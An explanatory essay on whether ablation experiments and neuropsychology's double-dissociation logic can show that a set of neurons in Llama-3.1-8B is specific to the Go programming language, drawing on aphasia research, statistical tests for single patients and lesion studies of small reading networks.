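# Can Ablation and Double Dissociation Show That a Neuron in a Code Model Is Language-Specific?

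## The claim and the background it needs

A code model is a language model trained at least partly on source code. It contains hundreds of thousands of small computing units called neurons, and researchers have recently begun looking for neurons specific to one programming language. Their main test is ablation, which means switching off a group of neurons and measuring what the model then does worse. Neuropsychologists reason similarly when they infer how the mind is organised from which abilities a brain injury impairs and which it spares.

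In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) claim that 315 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, are specific to the programming language Go. When those neurons are switched off, the share of Go problems that the model solves within three attempts falls from 34.76% to 4.27%, while the share of Python problems falls only from 46.34% to 44.51%. The benchmark has 164 problems in each language, so the model solves 50 fewer Go problems and three fewer Python problems.

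Whether an ablation experiment can support the conclusion that these neurons are specific to Go depends on what switching off a neuron does to a model and on what "specific" means.

### Neurons and ablation in a code model

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Some code models, such as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Yin and colleagues also tested, specialise in code. Llama-3.1-8B is a general model, but it counts as a code model too. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), about 17% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training data were code, or some 2.5 trillion tokens. Specialised models do not always program better. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* that newer general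 Llama models outscore CodeLlama, an older Llama model meant mainly for coding.

Llama-3.1-8B is a transformer, the standard design for language models. For each token, it keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both parts add their results to the vector. A neuron, in the usual sense, is one hidden unit of the feed-forward part. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, lists 14,336 neurons per layer for the 8B model, or 458,752 in all.

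Each neuron has three lists of weights, which training sets and which then stay fixed. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain how they work together. Write x for the token's vector (after a rescaling step), g for the neuron's gate weights, u for its input weights and o for its output weights. The neuron's activation is a single number:

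a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). The neuron then adds a × o to the running vector.

Swish acts as a soft gate that lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. If u · x is 2 and g · x is 3, the activation is about 5.7. If g · x is −6 instead, the activation is about −0.03, and the neuron contributes almost nothing. When the gate is open and u · x is below zero, the activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts its output weights from the vector. As Gerstner and Schütze note, the same neuron can therefore push the vector in opposite directions in different contexts. This gated design is called SwiGLU and is common in open models; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi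 K2 as using it.

Researchers use "neuron" to mean different things. Kargaran and colleagues use only the gate half, Swish(g · x), and treat a neuron as active when that value is above zero. Yin and colleagues count about 1.5 million neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, more than three times the number of hidden units in its feed-forward layers, and they also switch off units in the attention layers. Some of their 315 neurons may therefore not fit the formula above.

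Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value while the model runs. Yin and colleagues use zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the vector. Other researchers use the neuron's average activation or its activation on a different input. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) mostly take the value from a slightly altered version of the same problem, and get similar results with averages and zeros. Any of these replacements changes the vector that later layers work on. If the model does worse, either it was relying on the neuron's contribution or the replacement value itself disturbed the later layers. Ablation is still far more controlled than brain damage, because the experimenter knows exactly what was changed and can undo it.

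### Aphasia and two brain networks

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage in someone who had already acquired language normally. Stroke is the most common cause, and the damage is usually in the left half of the brain. According to Wilson's *Acquired Language Disorders* (2025), aphasia can affect speaking, understanding, reading or writing, in any combination. People who use sign language develop much the same disorder after damage to the brain's language areas, so the problem is not in the mouth or the ears. Aphasia is especially useful as evidence because many other abilities can survive it. Even people with severe aphasia can often still calculate, reason logically, work out what someone else is thinking and find their way around. Wilson cautions, however, that other deficits frequently accompany aphasia, probably because one injury often damages several brain networks.

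The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that respond when a person understands or produces language, whether spoken, written or signed. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) had 52 people read sentences and lists of pronounceable nonsense words. They varied the task, from pressing a button to answering questions about the meaning. In every task, the same spots in a given person's brain responded more to sentences than to nonsense words, though the locations of these spots differed somewhat between people.

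The multiple-demand network lies in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain and responds to many kinds of demanding task. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* gives working memory, holding back a response and switching attention as examples. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, this network responded to both sentences and nonsense words, as long as the readers had a task to do. Earlier studies that they review found no response when people simply read or listened. Programming is demanding, and it also appears to involve reading and writing a language. Either the multiple-demand network or the language network could plausibly support it, and studying a person with an injury to one but not the other would help settle which.

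### Single and double dissociation

A single dissociation is a case in which damage impairs one task and spares another. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955, was interested in damage to the temporal lobes, which impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. The philosopher Martin Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that Teuber saw it was not enough to show that the same damage spares the ability to tell things apart by touch, because discrimination by sight might simply be more vulnerable to temporal lobe damage. Better evidence would come from a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who showed the reverse pattern.

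| | Telling things apart by sight | Telling things apart by touch |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with temporal-lobe damage | Impaired | Spared |
| Patient with damage elsewhere | Spared | Impaired |

Either row alone is a single dissociation, and the two rows together are a double dissociation. Caplan (2018), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Double Dissociation*, gives a simplified textbook example in which damage to Broca's area in the frontal lobe impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area in the temporal lobe impairs understanding language.

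*Wanted*, a paper on studies of single patients, proposes that a patient shows a dissociation only if their performance is impaired on one task, normal ("spared") on the other, and significantly different between the two. Without the last condition, a patient who scored just below the cutoff on one task and just above it on the other would count as showing a dissociation.

In a code model, sets of neurons take the place of brain areas, and programming languages the place of tasks. The Go result fills in one row of the table. The other row requires a set of neurons whose removal ruins Python and spares Go, and such a set may not exist. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 language models. Removing the neurons they had picked out for Chinese hurt Chinese significantly more than English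 in every model, but removing those picked out for English hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five.

### Three meanings of "language-specific"

Yin and colleagues introduce language-specific neurons as "selectively responsive to individual programming languages". They then test the neurons by ablation and conclude that code models contain neurons "specialized for individual programming languages". Responding selectively to a language, having an effect when ablated, and being specialized for a language are three different properties.

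Response selectivity means a neuron is more active for one language than for others. Selective necessity means removing the neuron harms the model's performance on one language but barely harms it on the others. Dedicated function means the model uses what the neuron computes for only one language.

A neuron can have response selectivity without selective necessity. For example, a hypothetical neuron that is active only at the keyword "func", which begins a function in Go (Python uses "def"), has response selectivity for Go. But if several other neurons carry the same information, removing this one changes nothing, so it has no selective necessity.

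Suppose a neuron is active when a function call may have failed and the program has not yet handled the failure. Go programs usually return errors as ordinary values, so the line after a call is very often an error check. Python programs mostly leave failures to exceptions, a separate mechanism that needs no such line. Removing this neuron could severely reduce the model's performance on Go and barely affect its performance on Python. The neuron would then have selective necessity for Go without having a dedicated function, because it computes the same thing in both languages. The model would also use it in Python whenever a program had to check for a failure.

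Dedicated function does not guarantee the other two properties. The "func" neuron may well be dedicated to Go, but ablation would not detect this because the neuron's backups would compensate for its loss.

There is good evidence that the neurons that respond to a language in real models are not always the ones the model needs for it. Yin and colleagues also tried an older selection method, which looks only at how often neurons are active in each language. It picked out 1,260 neurons for Go, four times as many as in their own set, but switching them off only lowered the Go score from 34.76% to 33.86%. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* contains a similar warning. When Wu and colleagues chose neurons by how active they were for a language, instead of by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, the results for English changed markedly. Removing the English neurons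 now hurt English significantly more than Chinese in seven of the nine models they retested.

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines how models represent who did what in a sentence. Zeroing out neurons selective for the doer of an action made the smallest models about 2 or 3% worse at identifying the doer, but it made a larger model 14.4% better. The experimenters trained the models further after the removal, which gave the models a chance to compensate, so the result is weaker evidence than a plain ablation would provide. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a neuron's activity reveals what the neuron is needed for.

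A similar distinction between necessity and dedication arises in the study of brains. Davies separates the question of localisation, whether the temporal lobes are involved in visual discrimination while other areas are not, from the question of dedication, whether they are involved in nothing else. Teuber had evidence about sight and touch, but none on whether the temporal lobes also help to tell patterns of sound apart. The Go experiment leaves a similar gap because it covers only five programming languages and one benchmark. The 315 neurons might also matter for Rust, or for English prose about programming, and the experiment would not have shown it.

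Measuring selective necessity requires ablation, because researchers have to remove neurons and compare the harm across languages. They can measure response selectivity without ablation, by recording activations. The difficult question is whether ablation, perhaps with a double dissociation, can establish dedicated function.

### A set of neurons and a single neuron

The Go claim concerns a set of 315 neurons taken together. Yin and colleagues report no test in which they switched off one of them alone, and the effect of removing the whole set does not show what each neuron contributes. A few neurons might produce all of the effect. Or the set might contain many near-duplicates, so that removing any one makes no difference but removing them all does. Removing the whole set spared Python, but removing a single neuron might not, since two neurons with opposite effects on Python could cancel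 out when both are missing.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they write that individual neurons can encode several unrelated concepts, and that some of those they identified may take part in overlapping functions. Wu and colleagues met a related difficulty when they tried to induce a concept rather than remove one. When they forced a single neuron that was highly selective for the concept to a set value, the model's output got worse and the concept did not appear, but it did appear when they added a pattern spread across many units. A set of neurons can thus be selectively necessary for Go even if no single neuron in it is.

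## How neuropsychologists argue from damage to separate functions

In 1825 the French physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud proposed that two activities are separate if each can break down without the other. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, trace the idea of double dissociation back to him but credit Teuber's 1955 paper with the first clear working definition. The British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice later examined which versions of the argument are sound, most fully in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. Most of the difficulties he found also arise when researchers ablate neurons.

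### From two patients to two functions

In Teuber's example, call the sight task A and the touch task B, and call the patient with temporal-lobe damage patient 1 and the other patient 2. Davies sets out what each result adds:

1. Patient 1 does badly at A. This suggests that A depends on an area that includes the site of patient 1's damage.
2. Patient 2 does normally at A. This suggests that the area does not extend to the site of patient 2's damage.
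3. Patient 2 does badly at B. This suggests that patient 1 did not keep B merely because B is the simpler task and survives most damage.

Since patient 1 can still do B, the area that A depends on seems to play no part in B. By the same reasoning with the tasks swapped, the area that B depends on seems to play no part in A.

The second step addresses a worry that Teuber took from the psychologist Karl Lashley. Lashley had found that rats could no longer tell brightnesses apart only if one particular area was damaged, but they forgot a maze after damage to any area of similar size. If human vision were like the rats' maze memory, temporal-lobe damage would impair it even if the temporal lobes had no special role in vision.

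Teuber wrote that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof" of a specific function. Later writers were more careful. Lawrence Weiskrantz called it "a pragmatic argument" whose conclusion does not follow with logical certainty. Davies describes it as inference to the best explanation, in which separate functions would explain the results well but something else might explain them better.

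Since the 1960s, many researchers have used the argument to study how the mind is organised, paying less attention to where the damage is. For example, after surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could not form lasting memories of new events, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the leading theory at the time, in which information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, since HM might have lost only the later stage. Another patient, KF, had a severe head injury and could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned new pairs of words normally, which did not fit the theory. Shallice recalled telling Elizabeth Warrington, who first described the case to him, that it was "theoretically impossible". Together, the two cases favoured a theory in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

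### Why a single dissociation is weak

If a patient can read common words but not rare ones, the reason is that rare words are harder. As Shallice pointed out, nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate system for each. Lashley found the same effect of difficulty in rats. Damage to more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed their memory for a complex maze, while damage to as much as 50% left their memory for a simpler one intact.

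To see how large the effect can be, suppose a hard task and an easy task both depend on one resource, such as working memory, and damage reduces the amount available.

| Resource left | Score on the hard task | Score on the easy task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 90 |
| 75% | 70 | 89 |
| 50% | 40 | 85 |
| 25% | 15 | 60 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a hard task and an easy task use the same resource. As the resource is lost, the score on the hard task falls steeply from the start, while the score on the easy task stays almost flat until half the resource is gone, and then drops. A patient who has lost half the resource scores 40 on the hard task and 85 on the easy one. Shallice called such a result a resource artefact, because it looks like selective damage to whatever performs the hard task even though both tasks use the same resource.

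The Go result is open to the same objection. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer Go problems than Python problems before the ablation, so Go may be harder for it, and the 315 neurons may support both languages. The size of the effect makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model lost 88% of its Go score and only 4% of its Python score, so Python's curve would have to stay almost flat while Go's dropped steeply.

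### What a crossover rules out

A crossover excludes the explanation by a single resource, however much harder one task is than the other. Let r₁ and r₂ be the amounts of the resource that patients 1 and 2 have left, and let A(r) and B(r) be the scores that an amount r produces on the two tasks. Assume that having more of the resource never lowers either score. In a crossover, patient 1 does worse than patient 2 on task A, and patient 2 does worse than patient 1 on task B:

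A(r₁) < A(r₂)

B(r₂) < B(r₁)

The first line means that patient 1 has less of the resource than patient 2, because with as much or more, patient 1 would score at least as well on A. By the same reasoning, the second line means that patient 2 has less than patient 1. Both cannot be true, so one resource cannot produce this pattern.

The derivation compares the two patients on each task. Researchers often compare each patient's two scores instead, which is a much weaker comparison. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who differ only in how much of one resource they have left, 75% and 30%. Scores on one task fall in proportion to the loss. Scores on the other barely change until about 30% of the resource is gone, then fall along an S-shaped curve. The scores below are invented to fit that description.

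| | Resource left | Task A (proportional) | Task B (S-shaped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 75% | 75 | 98 |
| Patient 2 | 30% | 30 | 10 |

Patient 1 is better at B than at A, and patient 2 is better at A than at B. This apparent double dissociation arises only because the two performance curves cross somewhere between 30% and 75%. Patient 2 is worse than patient 1 at both tasks, as expected of someone with less of the resource.

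A graph of this example can be misleading because the lines cross when the patients are along the bottom and each task has a line, but not when the tasks are along the bottom and each patient has a line. Only a crossing of the patients' lines rules out the possibility that the tasks depend on a single resource.

Requiring each patient to be normal on one task and impaired on the other helps, but Davies points out that it does not fully solve the problem. Suppose that scores below 70 count as impaired. Patient 1 scores 69 on A and 95 on B, and patient 2 scores 71 on A and 40 on B. Both patients meet the requirement, but the two-point difference on A could easily be chance. If the patients are really equally good at A, patient 2 may just have less of a resource that matters more for B in that range. The difference between the patients therefore has to be reliable on both tasks.

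The derivation also assumes that more of the resource never makes either task worse. Kadlec and van Rooij show in *Beyond Existence* that a crossover excludes a single process only if both tasks improve, or both get worse, as the process becomes more efficient. This condition could easily fail in a code model. Suppose a single quantity controls how strongly the model prefers Go's syntax to Python's. An ablation that lowered it would harm Go and another that raised it would harm Python, so that one quantity would produce a crossover.

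Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a more demanding test called reversed association. Scores on the two tasks must move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. For example, an intact model might score 90 on both languages, then 40 on Go and 85 on Python after one ablation, and 85 on Go and 40 on Python after another. Both scores fall from the intact model to the first ablation, but between the two ablations one rises and the other falls. A single quantity cannot produce this pattern if each score either always rises or always falls as the quantity increases, even if one score rises while the other falls. This rules out the syntax preference, which could not lower both scores at once. The small loss on the "spared" language is therefore useful evidence, provided it is not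 just noise.

A perfect crossover can occur even when both tasks use the same two parts in different proportions. Suppose task A depends 80% on part M and 20% on part N, and task B depends 20% on M and 80% on N. With both parts intact, each task scores 100. Halving M lowers A to 60 and B to 90, while halving N lowers A to 90 and B to 60. This is a clear crossover, although both tasks use both parts. Some simulated neural networks produce double dissociations without having separate parts. A crossover can therefore show that more than one thing is involved, but showing that a part serves only one task requires further evidence.

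### What the argument assumes about damage, people and tasks

Researchers can learn about healthy minds from a patient's performance only if several assumptions hold. Fischer-Baum and Campana list four in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*: the mind consists of separable components, local brain damage can impair one component and leave others intact, everyone has roughly the same components, and damage does not create new ones.

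The last assumption, subtractivity, is the only one specific to research on brain damage. If a patient's brain developed an entirely new way of doing task B after the injury, normal performance on B would not show that B had been independent of the damaged part. A patient may, however, use existing components in a new way. For example, people with damage to a left-hemisphere area that normally responds to written words often show more activity in the matching area on the right. The function may have moved there, or the right side may always have had a weaker route for reading.

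The extra activity may even be harmful. In some people with aphasia, disrupting right-sided areas with magnetic pulses improved their speech. But when a second stroke damages the right side, patients can lose much of the language they had recovered, which suggests that the right side was helping. Fischer-Baum and Campana conclude that changes in brain activity have not refuted subtractivity, though they accept that a function that moves after an injury can mislead researchers about where it was before. A code model with fixed weights cannot reorganise itself this way, so subtractivity is a safer assumption for ablation, unless the experimenters retrain the model afterwards.

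The assumption that people share one architecture matters because a double dissociation usually combines results from two people. KF's memory might have been unusual before his injury. In *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, Shallice (1991) lists such individual differences as a possible source of error, along with resource differences and reorganisation. He argues that they are probably not critical, because research on patients and research on healthy people have reached similar theories. With ablation, researchers can remove two sets of neurons separately from the same model, so they need to assume a shared architecture only when they extend the conclusion to other models.

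Researchers also have to assume that their tasks measure what they are said to measure. KF did poorly with letters and words as well as digits, which suggests that his difficulty was not just with numbers.

The issue is harder in *Agrammatism and Paragrammatism*, a study of grammar by Matchin, Basilakos and colleagues (2020). People with aphasia retold the story of Cinderella, and four experts judged the grammar of the 53 whose speech they could rate. Some speakers left out small words and endings, as in "Cinderella very dress up". Others used full sentences but got the grammar wrong, as in "she came the house". Critics of the distinction had argued that both groups might have the same problem with grammar, and that the first group simply found it hard to produce speech. Matchin and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis controlling for words per minute, and the two problems were still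 associated with damage to different brain areas.

### Why researchers trust dissociations more than associations

When a patient loses two abilities together, the abilities may depend on the same component or on separate components that happen to lie close together. A stroke usually damages the tissue that a blocked artery supplied, and the boundaries of that tissue need not match those of any function.

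Studies of large groups of patients confirm that this is a serious problem. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, which covers 581 stroke patients, damage to many brain areas tended to occur together. As *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* explains, any area that strokes often damage along with the critical one will also seem to be associated with the lost ability. Collecting more patients does not remove the error, because the blood vessels bias every sample in a similar way. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, found that the standard method of testing each point in the brain separately mislocates functions for this reason.

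A dissociation is easier to interpret. If the patient can still do task B, then whatever B needs must still be working, however widespread the damage. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, where they argue from patients with severe aphasia who can still reason logically. The objection about hard and easy tasks still applies to single dissociations, but it becomes less plausible the closer the first ability is to being completely lost, because a task that patients can still do with almost none of a resource can hardly depend on it.

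In ablation, the experimenter chooses which neurons to remove, so the damage doesn't follow the layout of blood vessels, as it can in patients. Associations between deficits can still mislead, though. If removing a set of neurons harms the model's performance in both Go and Python, the set may contain neurons that the model uses for both languages, or it may contain some that it uses only for Go and others only for Python.

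### Comparing one patient with a small control group

To call a patient impaired, researchers need to know how healthy people do on the same task. They often have only a small control group, perhaps ten people of similar age and education. Counting how many standard deviations the patient is below the controls' average makes low scores look rarer than they are, because such a small group gives only a rough estimate of the average and standard deviation of healthy people in general.

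The usual solution is the Crawford–Howell test. *The R package singcar*, a guide to software for such comparisons, traces the method to a biology textbook by Sokal and Rohlf and credits Crawford and Howell (1998) with popularising it in neuropsychology. The test treats the patient as a sample of one:

t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the patient's score, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the control group, and n is the number of controls. Researchers compare t with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in s. The factor √((n + 1) / n) allows for the uncertainty in m.

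Suppose ten controls average 50 on task A, with a standard deviation of 10, and the patient scores 30. Then t = −20 / (10 × √1.1) = −1.91. With nine degrees of freedom, the one-tailed p-value is 0.044, so an estimated 4.4% of healthy people would score this low. The patient counts as impaired at the usual 5% threshold. Using the z-score of −2 instead would have given 2.3%.

Now suppose the controls' scores on task B also have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the patient scores 32. This gives t = −1.72 and p = 0.060, which is above the threshold. The patient counts as impaired on A and normal on B, even though the two scores are only two points apart.

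To find out whether A and B differ, researchers have to test the difference directly. When both tasks use the same scale, they can compare the patient's difference between the tasks with the differences among the controls:

t = ((x_A − m_A) − (x_B − m_B)) / √((s_A² + s_B² − 2 × c × s_A × s_B) × (n + 1) / n)

The subscripts stand for the two tasks, and c is the correlation between the controls' scores on them. If c is 0.5, the example gives t = −0.19 and a two-tailed p-value of about 0.85, so there is no evidence of a dissociation.

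*Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* (2005) reports that conventional criteria, which only test each task separately, very often find a dissociation in patients whose deficits on the two tasks are equal. Crawford and Garthwaite's criteria, which also test the difference between the two scores, kept the error rate acceptable.

The correlation can determine whether a difference is significant. Suppose the patient scores 15 points lower on A than on B, while the controls' averages are still equal. If the correlation is 0.5, t is −1.43 and the difference is not significant (p = 0.19). If the correlation is 0.9, healthy people rarely do much better on one task than on the other, so the same 15 points give t = −3.20 and p = 0.011. Bates and colleagues examined language tests and tests of spatial attention in two large groups of patients in Rome. When they ignored the correlation,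 they missed many dissociations, especially between closely related tests.

A "normal" score is also weak evidence that a patient has lost nothing. With the ten controls above, only scores below about 30.8 count as impaired, so a person who would have scored 60 before a stroke could fall to 31 and still count as normal. Treating a normal score as proof of no loss resembles a common error in psychology. According to *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, about 81% of psychology articles that discussed a nonsignificant result may have treated it as showing no effect.

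### Two separate effects and an interaction

The same mistake occurs when researchers compare groups or treatments. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, a paper on teaching statistics, uses an invented experiment on two drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. Drug A adds 25 seconds on average, which is significant, and drug B adds 10 seconds, which is not. Both estimates have a standard error of 10. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that drug A works better, because the difference between the drugs is 15 seconds with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

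Researchers often claim an interaction, meaning a difference between two effects, without testing for it. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles, in which about half of those with a suitable design made this error, and finds no improvement a decade later in studies that compared the sexes. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* gives the example of a well-known experiment in which the hormone oxytocin significantly affected how much money people transferred in a game that required trust (p = 0.04), but not in a similar game that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The experimenters concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

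Reports of double dissociations often rely on separate significance tests. In the abstract of their Cinderella study, Matchin and colleagues report that damage to Broca's area was associated with leaving out small words and endings (p = 0.001) but not with misusing grammar (p = 0.930), and that damage further back showed the reverse pattern. The p-values are far apart, and a direct comparison of the associations might well confirm that they differ, but separate tests are not a substitute for that comparison.

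An interaction alone does not establish a double dissociation either. In the earlier example with one shared resource, losing half of it lowered scores by 50 points on the hard task and 5 on the easy one. With enough measurements, that 45-point interaction would be highly significant, even though both tasks depend on the same resource. To rule out a shared resource in a code model, researchers need two sets of neurons and two direct comparisons. The model must do reliably worse at Go after losing the first set than after losing the second, and reliably worse at Python after losing the second set than after losing the first.

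## Double dissociations in systems without separate parts

### Four units that share two tasks

In a hypothetical network, four units all contribute to two tasks, A and B. The intact network scores 100 on each task, and removing a unit lowers each task's score by that unit's contribution to the task.

| Unit removed | Share of A | Share of B | Score on A afterwards | Score on B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
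| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 90 | 40 |

Removing unit 1 lowers the score on task A by 60 points and on task B by 10, and removing unit 4 does the reverse. This is both a crossover and a reversed association, yet every unit contributes to both tasks, as parts M and N did in the earlier example. Unit 1 contributes as much to B as unit 2 does, even though it looks like a specialist in A.

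The 10-point loss on the "spared" task shows that the tasks share units, but a pass-or-fail test can hide that loss. Suppose the network can do a task only if it keeps at least 80% of its support for that task. Removing unit 1 then makes A impossible and leaves B perfect, and removing unit 4 does the reverse, although each unit contributes as much to each task as before. Programming benchmarks work a little like this, because a generated program either passes all its tests or fails. The 315 neurons could therefore contribute something to Python even though the Python score barely changed in the Go experiment.

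A double dissociation can also arise where cells are specialised but not divided into separate groups. Davies quotes an example from Shallice's 1988 book. One patient sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and another has the opposite problem. The cells belong to one continuous map of the visual field, so it makes little sense to speak of one system for 9 degrees and another for 15.

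### Damaged reading networks

The shares in the four-unit network are made up, and one might doubt that training would produce anything similar. Researchers have looked into this with small networks that learn to read. Their work was a forerunner of recent experiments that looked for aphasia-like errors in damaged language models (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*; Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*).

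Most of the early work concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage in which a person may read "river" as "ocean". People with deep dyslexia usually read concrete words such as "table" better than abstract words such as "justice". One such patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones (Bullinaria, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, 2005). Another patient, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. The obvious explanation for this crossover is that the brain handles concrete and abstract words separately.

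Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, trained a network to turn the spelling of a word into its meaning, represented as a list of features. The network developed an attractor for each word, a stable pattern of activity that it settles into from any similar pattern, so an approximate meaning becomes the exact one. After damage, the network sometimes settled into the meaning of a related word, much as patients do, and it also confused words that looked alike. Damage to virtually any part of the network produced this mixture of errors, so the errors gave little indication of where the damage was.

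Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, then used a similar network to study concrete and abstract words. It learned 40 words, half concrete and half abstract, in similar-looking pairs such as "tart" and "tact". The concrete words had more features than the abstract ones, in line with an earlier theory of how their meanings differ. A direct pathway led from the spelling through 10 intermediate units to the meaning. A second pathway ran from the meaning units to 10 "clean-up" units and back, correcting the direct pathway's rough result. Another network turned the meaning into a pronunciation.

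The intact network read every word correctly. Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections, repeating each kind of damage 50 times. Three of their results show how the outcome depended on the place and the amount of damage:

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from spelling to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
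| 20% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Damage to the direct pathway impaired one kind of word more, and severe damage to the clean-up pathway impaired the other more. Mild damage to the clean-up pathway affected both kinds equally, so an experimenter who stopped at 20% damage would have missed the double dissociation.

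Both pathways process all 40 words. Plaut and Shallice explain the result by how much each kind of word depends on each pathway. Concrete words have many features and engage the clean-up units strongly, which helps the network recover their meanings when the direct pathway is damaged. The clean-up units contribute less to abstract words, so damage to the direct pathway causes more errors on them, but the network can still recover the meanings of many abstract words when the clean-up pathway is nearly gone.

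The activity of the intact network partly supports this account. Concrete words drove most clean-up units close to 0 or 1, while abstract words left them nearer to 0.5. Plaut and Shallice had also expected the direct pathway to bring abstract words closer to their final meanings than concrete words before clean-up began, but they found the opposite.

In 1995 Plaut looked more closely at individual damaged networks and described the result as double dissociation without modularity. On average, damage to the direct pathway impaired performance more on abstract words, and damage to the clean-up pathway impaired it more on concrete words. But random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Two networks with the same amount of damage in the same place could therefore show a double dissociation.

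In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (2024), Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson repeated the experiment with a simpler network. Its spelling units connected directly to its meaning units, which also connected to each other, and it had no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained 10 such networks on 80 words and made 10 copies of each, for a total of 100 simulated patients. Removing random connections from spelling to meaning usually harmed performance on abstract words more than on concrete words, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Removing connections among the meaning units harmed performance on concrete words more, with a few borderline exceptions after mild damage.

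This is weaker evidence than Plaut and Shallice's results. Malharin and colleagues counted any copy with a larger average error on one kind of word than on the other, without testing whether the difference was larger than chance would produce. Only 20 of their 80 words were abstract, so a few badly affected words could have shifted a copy's average.

### Double dissociations by chance

If random damage to one part of a network sometimes harms one task and sometimes the other, a researcher who examines enough damaged networks will eventually find two with strikingly opposite impairments. Juola and Plunkett make this argument in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), describing apparent double dissociations in a single-pathway network as the two tails of a bell curve.

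Davies reports a large test by Plunkett and Bandelow (2006), who trained one network to produce plurals of nouns and past tenses of verbs, both regular ("walked") and irregular ("went"). They made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted a skill as spared if a copy kept at least 95% of its original performance and as impaired if it kept no more than 50%. By this strict standard, 126 copies lost the irregular verbs but kept the regular ones, and one copy lost the regular verbs but kept the irregular ones.

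So a network with one pathway can produce a double dissociation, but it does so very rarely. The probability that two copies picked at random would form one is

2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

The factor of 2 is there because either copy could have the rarer deficit. But someone who searches all 13,720 copies for the best pair is certain to find it. So it matters a great deal how many patients or ablations a researcher looked at before choosing two to report.

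Bullinaria also argues that many of the networks in this literature are too small. In a small network, one unit may have so much influence on the output that it acts as a separate part. Bullinaria measured this by dividing each unit's contribution to an output by the sum of all contributions. With 30 hidden units, many individual contributions were larger than the sum because others cancelled them out, but with 100 hidden units very few were. When Bullinaria and Chater enlarged their networks in earlier work, the apparent double dissociations became single ones, in which irregular items were always more fragile. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before such results are reliable.

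This counts against the four-unit network, and perhaps against the reading networks too, with their 10 intermediate and 10 clean-up units. The layers of Llama-3.1-8B are far larger, so random damage to a few neurons should rarely matter. But researchers looking for Go neurons remove the ones that seem to matter most rather than a random selection, and even a very large network may contain a few neurons with an outsized influence.

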